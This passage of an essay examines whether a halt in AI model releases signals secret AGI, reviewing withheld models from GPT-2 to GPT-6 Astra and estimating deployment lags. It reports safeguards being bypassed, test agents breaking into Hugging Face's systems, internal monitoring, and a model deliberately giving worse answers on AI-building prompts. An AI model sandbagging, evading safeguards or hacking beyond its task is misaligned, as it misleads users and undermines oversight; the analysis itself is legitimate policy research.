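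If OpenAI had never released GPT-4.5, outsiders would have had to reason from its price. The programmer who charges $800 a day and writes 400 lines of code produces about 4,000 tokens a day, at roughly ten tokens a line. At GPT-4.5's output price, those tokens would have cost 60 cents. Even if a model wrote a hundred tokens for each one it kept, the bill would be $60, plus the cost of the text it had to read. Customers would gladly pay that for a model that could replace the programmer. If running costs are the real reason a company withholds a model, the model is therefore probably only a little better than the company's cheaper ones. The exception would be an AGI that needed more than about a thousand tokens for each token of finished code.

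### A model that disappoints

A company may announce a large model while still training it, then find that it is barely better than the last one. Releasing it would be expensive and embarrassing, whereas a delay gives the engineers time to improve it. The company has little reason to explain the delay, and a company with a secret AGI would have little reason to explain one either.

In April 2025, Meta released two models in its Llama 4 family and previewed a much larger one, Behemoth. PYMNTS's *Meta Delays Rollout of Behemoth AI Model Amid Performance Concerns* quotes a press release in which Meta called Behemoth "one of the smartest LLMs [large language models] in the world" and its most powerful yet "to serve as a teacher for our new models". Meta also said Behemoth beat models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on certain tests.

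Meta postponed the release of its Behemoth model from spring 2025 to June and then to "fall or later", according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Fortune's *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (2025). RTÉ's *Meta delays release of its 'Behemoth' AI model* reports that engineers were struggling to improve the model substantially and that staff questioned whether it was enough of an advance to release. In July, the New York Times reported that Meta had finished training Behemoth but held it back because it performed poorly in internal tests. By then the teams had stopped running new tests on it, according to Slashdot's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab Considers Shift To Closed AI Model*.

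Without those leaks, Behemoth would have looked very much like a hidden AGI. A rich company said it had a model better than its rivals' best, did not release it, and used it privately to train other models. Meta had never publicly committed to a release date, so an outsider could not have said the model was late. Its use as a teacher was weak evidence of AGI, because a teacher model only has to be better than the smaller models it trains.

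The leaks came from unnamed people, and Meta did not comment on the Journal's story. But two newspapers reached the same conclusion two months apart, and Meta's behaviour fitted it. investingLive's *Meta delays rollout of flagship AI model amid internal performance concerns* (2025) reports that executives were frustrated with the Llama 4 team and considered restructuring it, and that 11 of the 14 researchers behind the original Llama had left. A company that had just built AGI would probably not reorganise the team responsible.

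### Fear of distillation

A company may also keep a model private because it fears, with reason, that rivals will train their own models on its output (distillation). Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024) argue in the SemiAnalysis report *Scaling Laws* that many open-source and Chinese developers caught up quickly because they trained on text generated by GPT-4. Reuters later reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output to train domestic ones (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026).

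To protect themselves from competitors, companies have so far mostly withheld part of a model's output. When OpenAI released o1 in 2024, it showed users the final answer but not the full reasoning behind it, and cited competitive advantage as one reason. Rivals could have used that reasoning to teach their own models how to solve the same problems. Users could still buy access to o1 and measure what it could do.

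OpenAI and Anthropic have since developed safeguards to detect and block distillation, which appear to work well enough to hurt companies that depended on distillation. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that the Chinese company Z.AI planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date, partly because the safeguards had become more effective. Better safeguards should make leading companies less inclined to withhold whole models.

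When a company withholds a model for fear of distillation, it is hard to rule out that the company has AGI, because a company with AGI would have even more to lose from copying. But some company is always ahead of its competitors and has reason to fear distillation, even without AGI. Outsiders can look for evidence in what the company still sells. If copying is its main worry, it should be willing to offer the model to customers it trusts, or inside products that reveal little of the model's output. If it refused even those customers, fear of distillation would be a poor explanation.

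### A shortage of chips

A company that is short of chips may have to postpone its next model or turn away customers for the current one. In July 2026, Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, suspended new subscriptions because so many people wanted to use its new Kimi K3, according to DIGITIMES's *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap* (2026).

The Chinese developer Moonshot may soon have to postpone models because of limits on its access to overseas computing power. On 19 November 2026, the United States began to require licences for supplying Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Chinese developers had used these centres to access Nvidia chips without importing them. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and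 expects this to become a year or more if it loses overseas computing entirely.

The American rule is public, and so are some of Moonshot's efforts to get round the chip shortage, so a year without a release would be less suspicious than the company's release dates alone might suggest. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* says that the company has looked for Nvidia chips in Europe, primarily to run models and secondarily to train them. This suggests that Moonshot wants to serve more customers, although a company with AGI would also need chips to run its own automated researchers. Kimi K3 provides stronger evidence because it is open-source, so outsiders could examine it even while Moonshot was refusing new subscribers.

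Richer companies run short of chips too, but they can often slow a release instead of cancelling it. OpenAI first offered GPT-4.5 only to developers and to subscribers on its most expensive ChatGPT plan. It planned to add cheaper plans a week later and business customers the week after.

### A company that loses its staff, and a company with no products

A developer can also stop releasing new models because the people who built its earlier ones have left. In March 2024, Microsoft hired two of the three founders of the start-up Inflection AI, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and most of its staff. Inflection had raised $1.3 billion the previous year and had released its model Inflection-2.5 less than two weeks before the hires. Under a new chief executive, it turned to adapting AI for businesses and stopped trying to build the most advanced models.

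Judged only by its model releases, Inflection would have looked like a well-funded developer that stopped releasing models just after a success. The explanation was easy to find because Microsoft announced the hirings. The departures were also evidence against AGI, because founders who knew that their company had built it would have had a strong reason to stay, since their shares could have become enormously valuable.

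Other companies have not released any models, so they have no releases to stop. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024. He said its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else until then. Investors gave the company billions of dollars on those terms.

If a company plans not to release models, its silence is equally likely whether or not it has AGI, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Georgy Flyorov inferred a secret bomb project in 1942 because physicists had stopped publishing on fission, but he could have learned nothing from the silence of a physicist who had never published on it. The release-cessation test therefore works only for companies with a record of regular releases, and would miss AGI if a company without products built it first.

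### Claude 3.5 Opus

Outsiders eventually got a reasonably clear explanation in most of these cases, but never for Claude 3.5 Opus. Anthropic's Claude models came in three sizes at the time, with Haiku the smallest and Opus the largest. In June 2024, Anthropic released the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet and promised in the announcement, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, that 3.5 Haiku and 3.5 Opus would follow later that year. In October it released 3.5 Haiku and an improved 3.5 Sonnet, but not 3.5 Opus.

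The only public sign of a change was that Anthropic removed 3.5 Opus from its online list of models. In *Wayback Machine*, Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about AI, compared archived copies of the list. On 8 October, it included 3.5 Opus as coming "later this year", but by 22 October the model was no longer there. Willison thought Anthropic might have cancelled it or delayed it indefinitely. An Anthropic spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had decided, for marketing reasons, to list only models that were available and benchmarked. In a podcast interview released in November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company still planned to release the model but repeatedly declined to say when, according to a Bloomberg passage that Willison (2024) quotes.

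Observers then drew opposite conclusions. Bloomberg and The Information reported that large training runs had disappointed OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and many readers took the missing Opus as a sign that bigger models had stopped getting much better. Patel and colleagues wrote in December that Anthropic had finished training 3.5 Opus and that it had performed well. In their account, Anthropic kept it private and used it to improve Sonnet, both by generating synthetic data (training examples written by a model) and by helping with reward modelling, in which a model scores another model's answers during training. The improved Sonnet cost about the same to run as before, so Anthropic had little commercial reason to sell the more expensive Opus.

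In January 2025, Amodei appeared to deny this, writing in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that no larger or more expensive model had played any part in training 3.5 Sonnet. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* took this as a rejection of the story about Opus. But Amodei dated Sonnet's training to 9 to 12 months earlier, roughly January to April 2024. His denial may not cover the improved version released in October 2024, which Patel and colleagues had been writing about.

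The absence of Opus could not settle the argument, because Anthropic might have withheld the model whether it was weak or strong. Sonnet's improvement was ambiguous too, since Anthropic might have used Opus to help train it or improved it by other means. People who already believed that larger models would keep improving and people who doubted it could both fit the evidence to their views.

Understanding AI argued that if Anthropic had possessed a much better model, it could have sold it at a much higher price. OpenAI had just introduced a $200-a-month subscription for the most powerful version of o1, so there were customers willing to pay. Anthropic's decision not to try this suggested that Opus was not enough of an improvement over Sonnet for people to pay several times as much for it.

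This is persuasive, and it fits even the account by Patel and colleagues, who say that selling Opus made no economic sense once Anthropic had the improved Sonnet. If so, Opus could have trained well and still offered too little improvement over Sonnet to justify its cost. The two sides disagreed about whether larger models were still improving as expected, but neither account implies that Anthropic had anything close to AGI.

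Understanding AI notes that Patel and colleagues hinted that OpenAI was doing the same with a model codenamed Orion, supposedly using it to train smaller models instead of releasing it. OpenAI released Orion two months later as GPT-4.5, and customers found it very expensive and worse than o1 on most problems. This makes it more likely that 3.5 Opus's performance was also modest, though Anthropic's model may have been better than OpenAI's. Anthropic skipped 3.5 Opus and released its next Opus model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025.

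### A halt at one company and at several

How often a halt occurs without AGI depends on what counts as a halt. If it means that a company's largest model is late or missing, Anthropic's 3.5 Opus and Meta's Behemoth both count, as does OpenAI's GPT-5, which investingLive notes was also delayed. Google counts too, since according to Understanding AI it had gone more than a year without announcing a new model in its largest size by December 2024. All four companies would have set off a false alarm between mid-2024 and mid-2025. The probability of a halt without AGI, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio, is then so high that a halt is almost no evidence of AGI.

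None of the four stopped releasing models altogether. Google released the small Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, and Meta released its smaller Llama 4 models. A complete halt is rarer and would be better evidence of AGI, but a single company could also stop because it ran out of chips or lost its team.

Such problems are less likely to strike several well-funded companies in the same year. Suppose that a company without AGI has a 10% chance of a complete halt in a given year. If halts at different companies were independent, the chance of three companies all stopping would be 0.1³, or 0.1%. Suppose also that the chance of all three stopping is 5% if one of them has AGI. This is much lower than the 41% used earlier for a single company, because the other two would have strong reasons to keep selling. The likelihood ratio would still be 50, compared with about 4 for a halt at one company.

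But halts at different companies are not independent. If some shared problem had a 2% chance of stopping all three, the probability of a joint halt without AGI would rise from 0.1% to about 2.1%. The likelihood ratio would fall from 50 to about 2.4, which would make a joint halt weaker evidence than a halt at one company.

Several companies sometimes delay or withhold models at the same time because they face the same problem. In late 2024, the largest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all missing, apparently because all three had found that making models bigger brought smaller gains than they had hoped, while their small models were improving quickly. In November 2026, export rules and safeguards against distillation (training a model on another model's output) were delaying flagship models at both Z.AI and DeepSeek, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation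 crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). If a leading American company stopped releasing models, competitors that had been training on its output might slow down as well, and outsiders would see several halts with one cause.

Even so, commercial problems would probably not explain a complete halt at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together. Researchers who leave one of these companies often join another, so all three are unlikely to lose their teams at once. If results were disappointing, the companies could still sell smaller models, as they did in 2024. A severe worldwide shortage of chips might delay all of their new models, but it would also show up in chip prices and chipmakers' accounts. Without such a shortage, an observer would next have to rule out a government order or an agreement on safety.

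## Safety and government reasons for withholding a model

Commercial reasons for withholding a model are usually evidence that it isn't AGI. A model that disappoints its developers, or costs more than customers will pay, probably can't do most people's jobs. Safety reasons are harder to dismiss as a sign of AGI, because they apply only to models that are good at something. If a company says it is keeping a model private because the model could help criminals break into banks, that may be true and the model may also be AGI, since an AGI could presumably give the same help.

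A model can be too dangerous to sell without having general ability. The danger depends on how its most harmful skill compares with the world's defences, and that skill can exceed the defences long before the model could run a hospital ward or a sales team. Finding flaws in software suits AI particularly well because the model can read the code, an attack either works or fails, and thousands of attempts cost little, while most jobs have vaguer goals and slower feedback.

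Withholding a model for safety becomes weaker evidence of AGI as ordinary models improve, because companies without AGI also gain reasons to withhold their models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company with AGI has an 80% chance of withholding it on safety grounds. While lesser models are harmless, a company without AGI might have only a 5% chance of withholding one, which gives a likelihood ratio of 16. Once lesser models can break into well-protected systems, the chance for a company without AGI might be 50%, and the ratio falls to 1.6. An observer who initially thought there was a 10% chance that the company had AGI would raise that estimate to 64% in the first case and 15% in the second.

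### GPT-2

Inferring AGI from a withheld model would have been a mistake even when models were much weaker. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described its reading comprehension and translation as "rudimentary". OpenAI still withheld the trained model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", and released a much smaller version instead.

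OpenAI withheld the full model for about nine months. In May, according to MIT Technology Review, it switched to a "staged release" of progressively larger versions. The February version had been 8% of the full size, and the next was about a quarter. A version about half the full size followed in August, and the full model in November.

By August, OpenAI had found no malicious uses of the GPT-2 versions then available, according to a company report summarised in *How to Share Dangerous AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. This was although partners' research suggested that the model's output could be as credible as New York Times articles, and five other groups had already replicated the complete model. The case shows that a company may withhold a model over a danger that turns out to be small. The caution may still have been justified, since OpenAI could not have known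 in February what people would do with the model.

OpenAI's six-month review of its release records that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built a similar model, GROVER, and also held back the large versions. Several groups therefore withheld models in the same year over a shared worry, though none had anything like AGI.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic made a similar decision about a far stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not plan to make generally available. *Project Glasswing* (2026) described the model as better than "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access, for cybersecurity only, to 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software.

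Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for strong security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. When Anthropic tested the model on attacking known flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced 181 working attacks. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, produced two in several hundred attempts.

Mythos Preview was much less impressive at running a research project. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that it did too well on the company's automated AI research tasks for them to reveal its shortcomings. But people who worked with it every day found that it did "not seem close" to being able to replace research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones. In one session, a user twice asked it to check the facts in a tutorial it had written, and still found errors afterwards. In another, it ran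 about 160 further experiments, mostly on identical code, to try to get a better measurement by chance.

In a survey of 18 Anthropic staff, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had an even chance of doing so after three months' work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that a follow-up conversation would have lowered those numbers. The sample was tiny, and the company was judging its own product and had some reason to avoid declaring that it had automated AI research. But its account is easier to believe because Google, a competitor, also had access to the model, and a company that wanted to keep AGI for itself would be unlikely to share it with a competitor.

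The public waited nine weeks for a model of this class. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and gave Claude Mythos 5 to its cybersecurity partners. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. When Fable 5's safeguards detect a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. In early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

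Fable 5 makes dangerous skills a weaker explanation for any later halt in releases. If a company can block a model's hacking ability and sell access to the rest, it no longer needs to withhold the whole model because of that ability. An observer could reasonably ask why the company had not done this, as Anthropic did in June. The company might answer that its safeguards were not good enough yet, which outsiders would struggle to check.

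### The charge of marketing

After Fable 5 appeared, Gary Marcus wrote in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that Anthropic had "played the media like a fiddle". Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, described a routine of "scare, hype, release" that began with GPT-2. Several people behind the GPT-2 announcement, including Dario Amodei, later moved to Anthropic. Marcus also noted that Anthropic's valuation rose sharply after it declared Mythos too dangerous to release.

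Some evidence supports this. Anthropic stated in the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook on catastrophic risks, did not require it to withhold the model, so the company chose to do so. It also publicised the model's abilities at length while refusing to sell it. The valuation is weaker evidence, because investors might have paid as much for a company that released an excellent model.

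Machine Herald (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same charge, dismissing Anthropic's approach as "fear-based marketing". Days later, on 7 May, OpenAI began offering its own GPT-5.5-Cyber model to a small group of vetted security teams. OpenAI may have come to think the danger was real, or it may have copied the approach because it worked as marketing.

Outsiders could check part of Anthropic's account. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, acknowledged that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to get publicity, but thought the caution was warranted. He found that OpenBSD's developers had published a fix on 25 March for a flaw in 27-year-old code that matched Anthropic's description. He also quoted maintainers of the Linux kernel and of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, who said they had recently started to receive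 many good security reports made with AI.

The maintainers' evidence also slightly supports Marcus, because they were describing AI tools in general. Attackers could already get help from models on sale, so withholding Mythos gave defenders less of an advantage than Anthropic implied. According to a summary by Digital Applied (2026), the UK AI Security Institute confirmed that Mythos had completed a simulated takeover of a whole network, but noted that real systems often have additional protections. Anthropic later reported scanning more than 1,000 open-source projects and finding 6,202 serious vulnerabilities, but that count is the model's own estimate.

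Marcus treats the June release as proof that the danger had been exaggerated. But Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to release models of this class once it had better safeguards, and the public version did not offer the skills that had worried the company. It is fair to question how well the safeguards work. Testers in an external bounty programme spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that bypasses the safeguards for a wide range of requests, but the UK institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

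A shortage of chips might also have contributed to the withholding of Mythos Preview. Anthropic planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscription plans two weeks after launch and restore it when capacity allowed. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributes this plan to worries about computing capacity, and its reversal in July to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Mythos Preview cost partners more than twice as much per token as Fable 5, so offering it to everyone in April might have been difficult even without the risk of hacking.

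The capability was probably real, though the company probably welcomed the publicity too. Which motive was stronger matters little for recognising AGI, because a company could withhold a model well short of AGI either to protect the public or to frighten it. A company secretly keeping AGI for its own use would have had good reason not to hold a launch.

### Orders and requests from the US government

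Governments can also stop releases, and the United States did so twice within two weeks in June 2026. At the start of the month, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to set up a framework for pre-release access. Under it, companies could voluntarily give the government access to powerful new models for up to 30 days before a broader release, according to Fortune (2026).

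On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on them, which restrict the supply of technology to foreigners. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the order barred access for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Its older models stayed on sale.

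Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave more details, reporting that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify some software flaws. The model also showed how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could demonstrate the same exploit.

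If Anthropic's account is right, the order did not depend on an unusual hacking skill, let alone AGI. It may have been partly political. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military contracts, and in March the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk. Dean Ball, a former member of the administration, said on X that he couldn't tell whether the order was aimed specifically at Anthropic or came from extreme caution about national security.

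Anthropic trained a new safeguard against the Amazon technique, the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after being unavailable for 19 days. The order also fits poorly with the theory that a company is hoarding AGI, because it cut off some of Anthropic's own researchers as well as its customers.

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, and Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company opened a preview to around 20 companies on 26 June.

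OpenAI acted as though it wanted to release the model. It promised a broad release within weeks and objected that such restrictions should not become "the long-term default", Cybersecurity Dive reports. Altman told staff that complying was the best way to release GPT-5.6 widely as soon as possible, according to The Information. A longer delay would also have been expensive. The public launch came in July, and Willison (2026) quotes a report that credits it with lifting OpenAI's annualised revenue, which had risen 35% in the quarter to more than $40 billion.

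Government action is an especially difficult confounder because it can affect every company at once. Anthropic warned that applying the standard behind the June order to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Outsiders would then see OpenAI, Anthropic and Google stop releasing models at the same time. Commercial problems could hardly explain this, but the cause would be a government policy. The policy would probably become public, though, as the June order and the request to OpenAI soon did.

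The voluntary framework has a smaller but more regular effect. If companies use it, the government may have a finished model for up to a month before customers get it, so a gap of that length isn't evidence of AGI. The framework also gives people outside the company a chance to examine the model. If they found AGI, the company would no longer be the only one that knew, though officials might have their own reasons to keep quiet.

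### The quiet August and GPT-6 Astra

By August, some observers thought the whole industry was slowing down. On 19 August, the technology writer M.G. Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that AI was "sort of paused" at the frontier. He thought the companies might be frightened by what their newest models could do. He also listed less flattering explanations: they might want to keep out new competitors or cut spending before listing their shares, or they might have run out of computing capacity.

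The lull was less widespread than it looked, and only OpenAI had announced that it was slowing down for safety. Google had fallen behind for other reasons. GPT-5.6 had reached the public in July, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, less than four weeks before Siegler wrote. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic had just concluded that its most capable models did not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report.

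OpenAI had two reasons. First, its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Second, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed on 7 August that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in its forthcoming model, Astra. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, committed it to pausing development at that level until it had better protections.

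The pause affected work inside the company as well as the release. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and error, on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also extended its monitoring of models at work, which added roughly 20% to the computation being monitored.

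This is how a company would behave if it feared its model, and it is hard to reconcile with the motive behind the release-cessation test. A company that wanted to use AGI to get ahead in research would withhold the model from customers and use it more heavily itself, but OpenAI was also restricting its own use of Astra. Still, OpenAI could have had AGI and been afraid of it, and a company in that position might act the same way.

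On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, meaning that with the right tools it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one test, Astra built an attack that took control of a computer when its browser opened a file. The definition of Critical does not cover accountancy, teaching or management, so a model can reach OpenAI's highest risk level without being AGI.

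OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. Only its most advanced cybersecurity abilities remained in a limited preview, initially for a small group of testers. OpenAI acknowledged that this limit would stop some businesses and public bodies from doing legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The pattern was the same as with Fable 5: the company withheld the whole model for a few weeks and a single skill for longer.

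### The debate over ending public releases

In November, a more lasting halt became a serious possibility. On the 24th, Mills reported a debate about keeping future frontier models internal. The debate arose because many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their newest models could be released safely. Insiders described these models as far more powerful than anything the companies sold, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

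Some of the employees thought better safety techniques would solve the problem, but others weren't convinced. Several feared that executives would put profits first, so the debate does not show what the companies will do.

In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. Anthropic had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Neither company announced or ruled out an end to releases.

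The internal models did not yet far surpass human intellect in virtually every field, so the debate was probably not about superintelligence. This doesn't rule out AGI, because a system could do most paid work as well as people do without far surpassing them at anything. Mills leaves open whether the internal models can do most paid work that well.

Anthropic's reply suggests a way to judge a future halt in releases. Keeping a model private prevents customers from misusing it, but does little to protect the company's own systems if the model misbehaves. A company that stopped selling its models because it could not control them should also be restricting them internally, as OpenAI did with Astra. If it kept using them freely for AI research, the safety explanation would look incomplete, and the commercial incentives that Dwarkesh Patel describes for withholding models would look more relevant.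 Outsiders would need leaks or disclosures to know how the company was using its models.

### Applying the test to these cases

Suppose that an observer had announced AGI every time a leading company was known to be withholding a model better than any it sold. These cases would have produced six announcements:

| Announcement | Model withheld | Public release | AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2019 | GPT-2 | November 2019 | No |
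| 7 April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 9 June, as Fable 5 with safeguards | No |
| 12 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 1 July (Fable 5) | No |
| 26 June 2026 | GPT-5.6 | July | No |
| 7 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Disputed |
| 24 November 2026 | Internal models at Anthropic and OpenAI | None announced | Unknown |

The first four announcements of AGI would have been wrong. Anthropic's staff found that Mythos Preview was far from able to replace them, and members of the public who used the other models found none that could do most jobs at human level.

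Whether Astra counts as AGI is arguable. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra's release could eventually be seen as the start of AGI. Even if he is right, the test would have been right only by luck, because it assumes that a company with AGI withholds it, and OpenAI put Astra on sale within a month. An observer using the test would have announced AGI in August and withdrawn the announcement in September, when Astra became available to everyone.

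The rule is also too easy to trigger. Anthropic and OpenAI would each have triggered it twice between April and August 2026. If a company without AGI has a 90% chance of triggering it in a given year, the likelihood ratio is at most 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1, even if a company with AGI would always trigger it.

An observer who counted only a complete stop in a company's model releases as a sign of AGI would not have declared AGI on any of these dates. OpenAI published smaller versions of GPT-2 throughout 2019, Anthropic kept selling Opus 4.8 during the June order, and GPT-5.6 was on sale while Astra was delayed. This rule avoids the false alarms, but it would often miss AGI, because a company that had it could keep selling distilled models.

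One compromise is to wait until a company has gone six months without improving on its best public model. None of the completed cases would have met that condition, not even GPT-2, since OpenAI released a larger version of it every few months. But an observer following this rule would learn of a real halt six months late, and the company could have spent that time using AGI to build something better.

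## The gap between internal and public models

A graded version of the release-cessation test would track how far a company's public models fall behind the ones it uses itself. This might give earlier warning than waiting for releases to stop, because the gap would grow even if a company with AGI kept selling weaker models at its usual pace.

The difference between internal and public models can be measured in time or in ability. The **deployment lag** is the time between a model's first use inside the company and its public release. The **access gap** is the difference between what insiders and outsiders can do with the models available to them. An access gap can exist without a deployment lag. Anthropic launched Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for selected partners on the same day, but Fable 5's safeguards pass requests about hacking to the older Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's system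 card, Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests, while Mythos 5 scores far higher.

### Five ways a gap can open

*Model access for third-parties* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, lists five mechanisms, starting with the one its author expects to matter most. The author is mainly worried about how they affect outside safety researchers and auditors, but they also affect the public.

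The most serious gap is **non-release**, when a company never sells its best model or shares it with only a few partners. Outsiders can't see this directly if the company doesn't announce the model. In mid-2026 the author estimated perhaps a 10% chance that the current generation of models would be the last that practically anyone could buy. OpenAI has since put GPT-6 Astra on general sale. The author also thought it more likely than not that companies would reach superintelligence before widely releasing a superhuman AI researcher.

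Outsiders can measure **deployment lag** only after a release, and only if the company discloses when its staff began using the model.

**Safeguards** make a public model refuse requests that an insider's version would answer. The author expected them to matter little, but several commenters disagreed. One, who does strategy research at the think tank Forethought, said that Fable 5 blocked this work reasonably often. Another found that it refused anything about the early stages of training a model, even a toy one, while a third had done similar research for about two million tokens without trouble. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 also deliberately gives worse answers to prompts about building cutting-edge AI, which customers may not notice as they would a refusal. This limits what outsiders can learn about the model's ability to do AI research, which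 a company would have most reason to keep for itself.

**Prices and rate limits** are the easiest mechanism to observe because companies publish them. The author expects prices to rise as models use more computation and as chips become more valuable for research.

Finally, insiders may have better **elicitation techniques**, such as training a model further on their own tasks (fine-tuning). Outsiders can see whether a company sells fine-tuning but not how much its own staff gain from it. The author expects the gain to be small, since internal models are already well trained for internal work and much of that skill should carry over to other tasks.

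### Estimates of the deployment lag

Estimates for individual models range from six weeks to ten months, partly because they measure different things:

| Model | Lag | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About 7 months | End of pre-training | Public release, March 2023 |
| o1 | 10 months | The project Q* exists, November 2023 | Public release, September 2024 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first version | 2–5 months | Training | Public release, June 2024 |
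| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, improved version | 6–9 months | Training | Public release, October 2024 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 6 weeks | First internal use, 24 February 2026 | Announcement, 7 April 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview to Fable 5 | 15 weeks | First internal use, 24 February 2026 | Public release of Fable 5, 9 June 2026 |

The figures for GPT-4 and o1 come from Buck, in *How useful is the information you get*, an essay for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The GPT-4 figure starts at the end of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. The developer then spends months on further training and testing. Field and colleagues note that OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before it released GPT-4. The figure therefore includes months when the staff didn't yet have a finished model to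 work with. The o1 figure starts at an even earlier stage. Q* shows that OpenAI was working on the method in November 2023, but not that it already had a model as good as o1.

The ranges for Claude 3.5 Sonnet are based on Dario Amodei's remark in January 2025 that Anthropic had trained it 9 to 12 months earlier. He didn't say which version he meant, so the lag between training and release could be two to nine months.

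Claude Mythos Preview is the only model in the table whose lag is measured from first internal use, as the definition of deployment lag requires. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, puts the time from first internal use to announcement at six weeks or more. Observers disagree about which event ends the lag. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post on the blog AI Futures Notes from the early summer of 2026, counted four months and treated the lag as ongoing, because Anthropic had never released Mythos itself to the public. Measuring to the release of Fable 5 in June gives 15 weeks, but Fable 5 was an updated model, better than the one staff had first used in February.

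Two other estimates from 2026 are educated guesses. The LessWrong post estimates that public models run three to six months behind the best internal ones. Buck estimates that working inside an AI company is worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future, and says the company staff he asked gave a similar median. Buck's figure covers all kinds of information, including gossip and safety research, so it doesn't really measure deployment lag.

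Buck thinks that competition has shortened lags and would probably keep OpenAI from holding back a leading model for seven months again. He expects this to reverse if one company's AI speeds up its research so much that it no longer fears its rivals. A lengthening lag would then be a sign of automated AI research, but government involvement could also lengthen it. The LessWrong post predicts that lags will grow mainly because governments now take part in release decisions, and *Beware delaying public deployment* notes that California's AI law, SB 53, requires a company to publish a transparency report before it releases a frontier model. An observer would have to rule out such causes before treating a longer lag as strong evidence of automated research.

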